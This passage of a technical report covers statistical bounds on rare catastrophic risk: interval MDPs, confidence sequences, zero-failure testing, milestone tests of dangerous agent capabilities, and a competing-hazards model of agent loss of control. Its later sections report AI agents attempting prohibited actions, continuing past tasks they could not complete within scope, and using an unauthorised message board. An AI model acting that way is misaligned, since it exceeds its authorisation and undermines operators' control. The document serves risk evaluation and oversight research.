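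Also using the model's structure raised the average factor to 1.75. If an action has only two possible next states, for instance, one interval determines both probabilities. Leaving out transitions that can't affect the answer helped most. If the agent can move freely among a group of states, they all have the same maximum probability of reaching a target, so the transitions within the group don't need to be estimated. With simplifications like this for a specific question, the average factor was 91 and the highest was 1,579.

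These averages describe a requirement on individual transitions. In a separate experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues ran the baseline on a fixed set of samples, then looked for the smallest subset from which their own method gave an equally narrow range for the final probability. Across nine problems, their method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In the best case, it needed 455 samples where the baseline used 61,140.

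### Bounds on cost

The intervals for g, q and r also put the expected number of steps, (1 + q)/(g + qr), between 9.0 and 11.2. The company therefore knows the mean length of a migration to within about 12%, but the unsafe probability only to within a factor of 14.

Sampled runs alone could not give an upper limit on the mean length. Budde and colleagues explain that no statistical method can do so when the cost of a single run is unbounded, because a very rare run may have a high enough cost to dominate the mean. The interval MDP adds a lower bound of 0.09 on the probability that each step in W finishes the task, which makes very long runs rare.

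The damage from a catastrophe has no such structure, so an upper limit on its mean requires a cap on the largest possible loss. When there is a cap, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which gives the upper limit by moving a share √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observations from the lowest values to the cap. Suppose ten failures each cost 1,000 and no failure can cost more than 41,000. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the share is 0.43, so the upper limit on the mean loss is about 18,200. This margin is very wide, but in the earlier example ten such failures could easily occur even though the true mean was 5,000.

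### What must be known beforehand

The bounds above assume that we know which transitions are possible, in particular that W never leads directly to U. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) shows how the calculation changes without this knowledge. Its method also assigns each observed next state the lower limit on its probability, but sets no upper limits. All the remaining probability goes to the worst possible next state if the possible next states are known, and otherwise to an imaginary state with the worst possible value.

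| Treatment of the remaining 0.03 from W | Upper bound on h(W) |
|---|---|
| Worst states first, up to their upper limits | 0.032 |
| All to D, the worst possible next state | 0.072 |
| All to U, because a direct move might exist | 0.26 |

A modeller who doesn't know which transitions are possible can instead assume that every non-zero transition probability is at least p_min, although data cannot confirm this assumption. If p_min is 0.001, trying an action 4,603 times reduces the chance of missing a particular possible next state to at most 1%.

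Ashok and colleagues ran their method for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems. When the method was given the number of next states for each action, the gap between the upper and lower bounds fell below 0.01 on 15 problems and to 0.096 on the other. When it was given only p_min, the gap fell below 0.1 on six problems and stayed at 1 on five, where the bounds therefore gave no information about the answer. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues later found, in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), that the original code did not divide δ properly, so these results may be somewhat too favourable.

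The method still improved greatly on its predecessor. On a toy problem with two equally likely outcomes, the older algorithm needed more than a billion steps before it could update any estimate, while the new one could lower its upper bound from 1 to 0.68 after five observations.

### Guarantees without that knowledge

Without either kind of knowledge, Yang, Littman and Carbin's impossibility result applies, and no finite amount of data is enough. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, credit the result to Alur and colleagues (2022) as well. Alur and colleagues also proved that no general translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies, so a learner can't avoid the problem by using the guarantees for discounted rewards.

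Palasamudram and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that needs no prior knowledge of the probabilities. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the allowed error and the required accuracy to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates enough runs to meet those requirements if the assumption is correct.

Eventually the guess is low enough, and the required accuracy is finer than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, each stage returns an optimal policy unless its data are misleading. The failure probabilities allowed at each stage have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

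In the running example, the smallest transition probability is 0.002 and the two actions differ in risk by 0.0059, so the guarantee begins at stage 9. The chance that the algorithm ever selects the fast action from then on is at most 1/256. But calculating the starting stage requires the true probabilities. If the program also had a hazard with a probability of one in a million, the guarantee would not begin before stage 20, and the output would not show whether it had begun. The theorem shows that the algorithm eventually learns the best policy, but an operator can't use it to decide when to start relying on the algorithm.

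### Quantities shared between transitions

In an interval MDP, the row of transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. If several rows depend on the same unknown quantity, the bounds therefore also cover combinations of rows that cannot occur.

Suppose a backup fails with probability θ for each batch of records, and the program copies five batches in a fast step and one in a careful step. Then q is about 5θ for the fast action and θ for the careful one, which matches the example's 0.01 and 0.002. Suppose tests of the careful action give intervals of [0.001, 0.005] for its q and [0.045, 0.055] for its g. Tests of the fast action give an interval of [0.005, 0.015] for 5θ, so θ is at most 0.003. This lowers the upper bound for the careful action from 0.022 to 0.013 without new data on that action.

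The shared quantity can also show which action is safer when their separate bounds overlap. The careful action's unsafe probability now lies between 0.0009 and 0.013, and the fast action's between 0.0023 and 0.032. Both actions have the same θ and r, so these cancel when we divide the fast action's odds of failure by the careful action's. The ratio is five times the careful g divided by the fast g, which lies between 2.0 and 3.1. The careful action therefore at least halves the odds of failure, whatever θ and r are.

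Schnitzer and colleagues generalize this idea. They write each transition probability as a formula in a few unknown parameters and pool the counts of transitions that have the same formula. The set of parameter values consistent with all the resulting confidence intervals contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

Finding the best robust policy for that set is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest value of each formula over the set, usually by linear programming, and use these bounds as the narrower intervals of a new interval MDP. The rows are again independent, but each interval now reflects all the data.

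The comparison used the same 100,000 simulated runs for each method, at 99.9% confidence. For a model of a Mars rover with about 192,000 states, ordinary intervals with pooled counts placed the success probability of the best policy between 0 and 0.797. The new intervals placed it between 0.488 and 0.515, and the calculation took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for the ordinary intervals. A more exact version, which solves a linear programme for each state and action in every round, did not finish within two hours.

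The method depends on the formulas being right. If careful steps can also damage the backup in some other way, evidence from fast steps will make the careful action look safer than it is. Such a mistake sometimes shows up as a set of restrictions that no parameter values satisfy. When the formulas are right, the probability of getting such a set is at most δ.

### Stopping when the result looks good

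The intervals described so far assume that the testers fix the number of observations in advance. Testers often check the result after each batch and stop when the interval is narrow enough or the risk looks acceptable. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one check, but over ten equally spaced checks the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 19%. Testers who use the results to decide when to stop can end up reporting one of the intervals that misses.

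Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some transition probabilities, the standard intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson, are certain to miss the true value at some point if they are checked endlessly as data accumulate. This happens because the random error in an observed frequency, measured in standard deviations, keeps reaching new highs, although very slowly.

When failures are rare, stopping a test as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough tends to make a system look safer than it is. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed failure frequency is closer to zero, so testers are more likely to stop when they happen to have seen few failures.

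Even the test of 1,000 migrations breaks the rule slightly, because the number of visits to D was not fixed beforehand. It depends on how earlier visits ended, since a run that loses its data cannot return to D.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, this flaw invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier algorithms that alternate between sampling and solving an interval MDP, including the one in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*. Budde and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where only two of ten tools that could sample until they reached a chosen precision used a sound method by default.

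One solution is to plan the sample size from a pilot test. The testers use part of δ for a rough estimate of q, then calculate how many observations they need for the worst value of q that the pilot hasn't ruled out. If the pilot shows that q is below 0.02, a half-width of 0.001 at 99% confidence takes a little over 130,000 observations, compared with 1.66 million if q could be anything.

Another solution is to give each check its own share of δ. Ashok and colleagues halve the share each time, so the tenth check gets δ/1,024. Kueffner and colleagues show that making the share inversely proportional to the square of the check number is better in the long run, and this gives the tenth check about δ/164. If the checks are equally spaced, halving the share stops the intervals from shrinking to zero, because the logarithm of the share's reciprocal then grows as fast as the number of observations.

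### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. Testers can therefore check it as often as they like and stop for any reason.

Kueffner and colleagues build one such sequence by testing every candidate value p for a transition probability. If the transition has occurred k times in n tries, the method predicts that it will occur on the next try with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After each observation, the method divides the probability it predicted for the actual outcome by that outcome's probability under p, and multiplies the result into a running product.

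If p is the true value, the product has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The method therefore rejects p as soon as the product exceeds 1/δ. Multiplying out the predictions shows that the values that pass after n tries are those with

(n + 1) × P(exactly k occurrences in n tries, given p) ≥ δ.

This gives an interval for r of 0.025–0.245 for the 99 visits to D with ten losses and the same share of δ as before, compared with 0.042–0.196 for Clopper-Pearson. Using such intervals for g and q as well widens the range for h from 0.0030–0.026 to 0.0014–0.041. But the testers can keep adding migrations until the range is narrow enough, and they don't have to account for the number of visits to D being random.

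Confidence sequences can also require fewer samples than older ways of allowing for repeated checks. Kueffner and colleagues counted how many samples 20 methods needed to reach a required precision on a set of benchmark models. They divided each count by the lowest count for the same model, then averaged these ratios to score each method. Their best method scored 1.3. It keeps one confidence set for a whole row of probabilities, so it does not have to divide δ among the next states. Their corrected version of the 2019 algorithm scored 50, and they base their claim of needing 50 times fewer samples on that score.

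Much of that gain comes from sources other than confidence sequences. The conventional procedure scored 5.9 when it used Clopper-Pearson intervals and let the share of δ fall with the square of the check number. That version needs about 4.5 times as many samples as the best new method. Part of this difference may come from how the new method updates the bounds during sampling, which directs later runs towards the states that matter most.

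## Bounding the risk when tests record few or no catastrophes

A confidence interval for an event's probability has an upper limit even when the event has never occurred. That limit depends on how many times the event could have occurred, so a company whose tests show no data loss can still calculate how large the risk might be. The most direct way is to test the whole task and count the runs.

### Whole-task tests with no failures

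If the unsafe probability is h, then n independent runs all avoid the unsafe set with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this probability equals 0.05:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 100 fast migrations without a loss, the plug-in estimate of the risk is zero, but the 95% upper limit is 0.030, about three times the true risk of 0.0099. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 migrations without a loss, and lowering it to 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

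A few failures only raise the number of runs needed. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. They must choose the number beforehand, because adding runs after a failure until the limit looks acceptable is a form of repeated checking that invalidates an ordinary interval.

A program can meet a risk limit and still be unlikely to pass the test for it. The careful action has an unsafe probability of 0.0040, which meets a limit of 0.005. A test that allows no failures needs 598 runs to demonstrate this, and the careful action has only a 9% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a program needs a true risk of about 1/28 of the limit.

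### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

Some systems have to meet far lower limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

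One proposed shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued, finding enough bugs to bring each program's failure rate down to the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, then two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the probability of system failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 0.01.

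Testing also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times more often than independence implies. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted.

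Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with the observer's earlier beliefs. They show that an observer who starts with no information and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds to another t hours without one. An observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe that the system meets this requirement before the test begins.

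A good development record adds little to this belief. If all n earlier projects met their reliability requirements, an observer who began with no information should assign probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one doing so. After five successes this is 6/7, leaving a 1/7 chance that the new system falls short.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the basic message of their earlier work was valid, but they objected to readers inferring a fixed numerical limit from it. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts about such tests are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges each result is correct.

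Suppose there is a 1% chance that this judging program cannot recognise data loss, and that, if it cannot, the risk of a loss is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, and even a billion more clean runs would not bring it below that.

### Testing a dangerous task in stages

Testing a task in stages can bound small probabilities with far fewer tests than testing the whole task at once. If an agent passes each of four stages with probability at most 0.1, whatever happened in the earlier stages, it passes all four with probability at most 0.0001. Evaluators of AI agents use this idea when the unsafe state is the agent's completion of a dangerous task. They divide the task into k milestones, put the agent in a prepared state before each one, and run it from there a few times. For a given number of runs, the bound is lowest when the agent never succeeds.

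Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study such records in an October preprint, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. In their model, the agent must pass the milestones in order and may make B attempts in total. Each attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Under full reset, a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start of the task. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.

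To complete the task under full reset, the agent must succeed k times in a row. This streak can end at any attempt from the kth to the Bth, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions. For each position, the probability of the streak is at most the product of the pᵢ, so

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) p₁p₂…pₖ.

Under full retention, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, and the bound becomes

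P(completion within B attempts) ≤ C(B, k) p₁p₂…pₖ,

where C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. For four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 under full reset and about 3.9 million under full retention.

Many tasks lie between these extremes because the agent can save its progress at some milestones. If these checkpoints divide the task into *a* segments, and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment, the multiplier is C(*B* − *k* + *a*, *a*). In the same example, the multiplier is 4,753 for two segments of two milestones each.

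The last step is to use the test results to bound the product of the pᵢ. Suppose the agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on any one pᵢ is 0.31. But the four are very unlikely to all be that high, because the agent would then fail all 40 runs only once in 2.56 million times.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore consider every combination of probabilities that gives the whole test record at least a 2.5% chance. The product is largest, at 0.00006, when all four probabilities equal 0.088. To support the same limit by testing the whole task, one would need about 61,000 runs without a catastrophe.

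If the probability of completion must stay at or below 1%, the 40 failed runs justify allowing up to 169 attempts under full reset and 10 under full retention. The 10 comes from an exact calculation; the bound above gives 9. A computer-assisted calculation raises the 169 to 185. The 40 failures come from tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which each of two language models failed all 40 runs.

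The difference between the two rules grows with the number of attempts. To keep the probability of completing four milestones in a million attempts to at most 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 1,200 failed runs under full reset but 16 million under full retention.

The checkpoints also affect which milestones the testers should concentrate on. With enough attempts, an agent is almost certain to get through a short segment even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, so tests of that segment contribute almost nothing to the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of rare completion, the most efficient design divides nearly all its tests equally among the milestones of the segments that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

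### From prepared tests to deployment

These bounds apply to deployment only if the agent's success probabilities there are no higher than those measured from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. It must hold after every possible history, including anything the agent remembers and any user guidance. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or complete the task by another route.

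Testers can underestimate the risk if the condition holds only on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and it may make two attempts. With probability r (not the running example's r), a hidden factor makes every attempt in the run succeed. Otherwise every attempt fails. Testers who begin each test with a fresh run will find a success rate of r at both milestones and calculate a risk of r². The true risk is r, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 0.01, the true risk is 1 in 100, but the testers calculate 1 in 10,000.

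If dependence of this kind can be arbitrarily strong, testing in stages loses its advantage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare their result with a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo, which applies to systems that fail only when every component fails and does not assume independence. For the 40 failed milestone runs, this bound gives an upper limit of 0.092 for one pass through the task, instead of 0.00006. Forty tests of the whole task would have given almost the same limit.

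Testers also cannot check the assumption when the record contains no successes. The obvious check is to compare runs that start from the prepared state before the second milestone with runs in which the agent got there unaided, which is impossible if the agent never passes the first milestone. Testers could make the comparison on an easier task of the same kind, but they would then have to assume that the result carries over to the dangerous task.

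Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

### Estimating risk from execution logs

An execution log records how a run ended and after how many attempts, details that a count of successes and failures leaves out. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses these details. In its setup, the agent may make up to K attempts. Each attempt can end the run in approved completion, a safe stop or an out-of-scope effect, meaning one the operator has not authorised. Otherwise the agent tries again.

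The three outcomes compete, because whichever comes first ends the run. This is the first-passage problem from the start of the report with an out-of-scope effect as the unsafe state. Let e be the probability that an attempt has an out-of-scope effect, given that the run is still going, and let z be the probability that it ends the run in any of the three ways. If both stay constant, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

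F(K) = (e/z) [1 − (1 − z)^K].

The factor in brackets is the probability that the run ends within K attempts, and e/z is the share of endings that are out of scope.

Bouke uses two agents to show why the ratio of completions to out-of-scope effects is not enough. On each attempt, one agent has a 0.01 chance of completing the task and a 0.01 chance of causing an out-of-scope effect. For the other, both chances are 0.10. Neither ever stops safely. Without a limit on attempts, both have an out-of-scope effect in half of all runs. Within ten attempts, the probability is 0.091 for the slower agent (Bouke gives 0.092) and 0.446 for the faster one. If the operator accepts a 5% risk per run, the slower agent may make up to five attempts, while the faster one exceeds that risk on its first.

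Safe stops matter most when the task is impossible. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 0.10 chance of completing the task, a 0.01 chance of stopping safely and a 0.01 chance of causing an out-of-scope effect. Without a limit on attempts, 8% of its runs end in an out-of-scope effect. If the task cannot be completed and the other probabilities stay the same, the figure rises to 50%, or to 100% if the agent also never stops.

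The probability e depends on the environment as well as the agent. Bouke writes it as the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope times the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one evaluation Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The 12% success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do under weaker controls. If the environment blocks every such attempt, the evaluation will record no out-of-scope effects, however often the agent tries.

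### Runs that reach the attempt limit

Runs that use up all their attempts are censored, so the testers know only that nothing had ended them by then. Bouke estimates the risk with the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For each attempt, it divides the number of out-of-scope effects by the number of runs still under observation and multiplies this by the estimated probability that a run lasts that long. It then adds up these products over all attempts.

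Suppose testers give 100 runs a limit of ten attempts and another 100 a limit of twenty. In the first ten attempts, 10 of the 200 runs end out of scope and 90 end in other ways. Of the 100 runs still going, 50 have reached their limit and 50 continue. Five of these 50 then end out of scope before their twentieth attempt. Counting failures would give 15/200, or 0.075. The estimator gives

10/200 + (100/200) × (5/50) = 0.10.

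The simple count is too low because it counts the 50 runs that stopped at ten attempts as safe.

This calculation requires the testers to set the limits in advance. If they cut a run short because it looks dangerous, the remaining runs are safer than average and the estimate is too low. An agent that knows its limit may also behave differently as the limit approaches. The estimate is still valid for the limit tested, but may not apply to a longer one.

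As with the earlier Markov model, more detailed logs do not make up for a lack of data. When z = 0.10, 10,000 attempts amount to about 1,000 runs. If none of those attempts has an out-of-scope effect, the 95% upper limit on e/z is 0.003, the same as for 1,000 clean runs.

### Many copies of the same agent

If N copies of an agent run independently, and each has probability F of causing an out-of-scope effect, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For a thousand copies with F = 0.001, this is 0.63. But copies of one model on similar tasks may not be independent. Bouke notes that, without independence, the probability can be anywhere from F to the smaller of 1 and NF (here, from 0.001 to 1).

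The expected number of out-of-scope effects is one at both ends of that range, so the lower end isn't necessarily better. If all thousand copies share the same hidden weakness, the chance that any of them has such an effect may be only 0.001, but if it happens, all thousand have one at once.

Running N copies for K attempts each also carries a different risk from running one copy for NK attempts. Ten copies of Bouke's slower agent, with ten attempts each, have a 0.62 chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. A single copy with a hundred attempts has a 0.43 chance, because its run ends as soon as it completes the task. If the copies can exchange information, neither figure necessarily applies, because what one copy finds may change the probabilities for the others.

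### What published evaluations record

Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents, all published between January 2025 and September 2026, to see whether they contained the information the model needs.

| Recorded or released, at least in part | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
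| Both of these outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 23 |
| Running out of attempts, separately from failure | 20 |
| A record of each step | 26 |
| Every field needed to estimate the full model | 0 |

90 evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its limit. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of elapsed time, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

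According to 13 of the 22 incident reports, the agent continued instead of stopping; 5 reports did not mention stopping. Six described tasks that the agent could not have completed within its authorised scope, and nine left this unclear. The environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 cases, but this proportion means little because developers seldom write an incident report unless something has happened. The reports do not include the number of out-of-scope attempts that the environment blocked, so they can't be used to estimate how often out-of-scope attempts succeed.

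One developer's figures do allow a rough comparison. Its evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks, and the ratio of risks per attempt could be very different, since agents may have made many more attempts at the tasks they couldn't solve.

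The audit has weaknesses. One person made the first assessment, and a second then checked all the incidents and a sample of 30 evaluations. On the incidents, they agreed 86% of the time about whether several agents had coordinated, but only 55% of the time about whether the task was possible. On the detailed questions about evaluations, agreement ranged from 50% to 80%. Bouke then went back to the sources for 50 evaluations, including all that had released step-by-step records. None of the evaluations with these records meets all the conditions, even if every partial or unclear answer is counted in its favour.

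### Checking a risk figure

To check for history dependence, a reader can group the observations by what happened earlier in the run. In the first section, one version of the example had a 0.10 chance of losing the data on the first visit to D and a 0.50 chance on later visits. In that version, 1,000 fast migrations include about 91 first visits and 8 later ones. About 4 of the later visits end in data loss, while a model with a single probability of 0.10 predicts about 1. If that model were right, 4 or more losses in 8 visits would occur about 0.5% of the time. A test of 100 migrations could not reveal the difference, because it would include less than one later visit on average.

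The attempt number can serve the same purpose. In the example with two attempt limits, 5% of runs ended out of scope in the first ten attempts, and 10% of the runs that continued did so in the next ten. If this difference is real, a constant e estimated from short runs understates the risk of long ones. The difference could mean that the agent takes riskier actions over time, or that the tasks left after ten attempts are harder. It could also be chance, since there were only five events among the longer runs.

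Correlated runs make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a company records 3,000 clean migrations, all on the same ten installations. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.001. But if the danger comes from a hidden flaw that only some installations have, the company has made only ten independent observations. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of all installations could have the flaw. When some runs have failed, the reader can check whether the failures are concentrated in a few installations, tasks or dates.

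Comparing the model's predictions with data not used to fit it can also reveal errors. For the fast action, the model predicts that about 122 of 1,000 runs will still be going after 20 steps, give or take 10. If a log had 200 such runs, something in the model would be wrong. A count of 120 would support the model's figures for ordinary steps but provide almost no evidence about r, because so few runs ever visit D. As Butler and Finelli point out, experiments can prove a reliability model wrong, but they can't show that it is accurate for failures too rare to observe.

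Finally, the test conditions should match those of use, including the version of the program, the mix of tasks, the number of attempts allowed and the strength of the controls. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

Even after a long test, the upper limit on the risk can be high if the test tasks differ slightly from those in actual use. Suppose the agent has completed 2,995 clean runs, all on possible tasks, but one in twenty tasks in actual use is impossible. At 95% confidence, the test gives an upper limit of 0.001 on the risk for possible tasks but no limit for impossible ones, so the upper limit on the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051. More tests on possible tasks would hardly change this. Adding 59 clean runs on impossible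 tasks would lower it to 0.0034, although the confidence level would fall to 90% because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.
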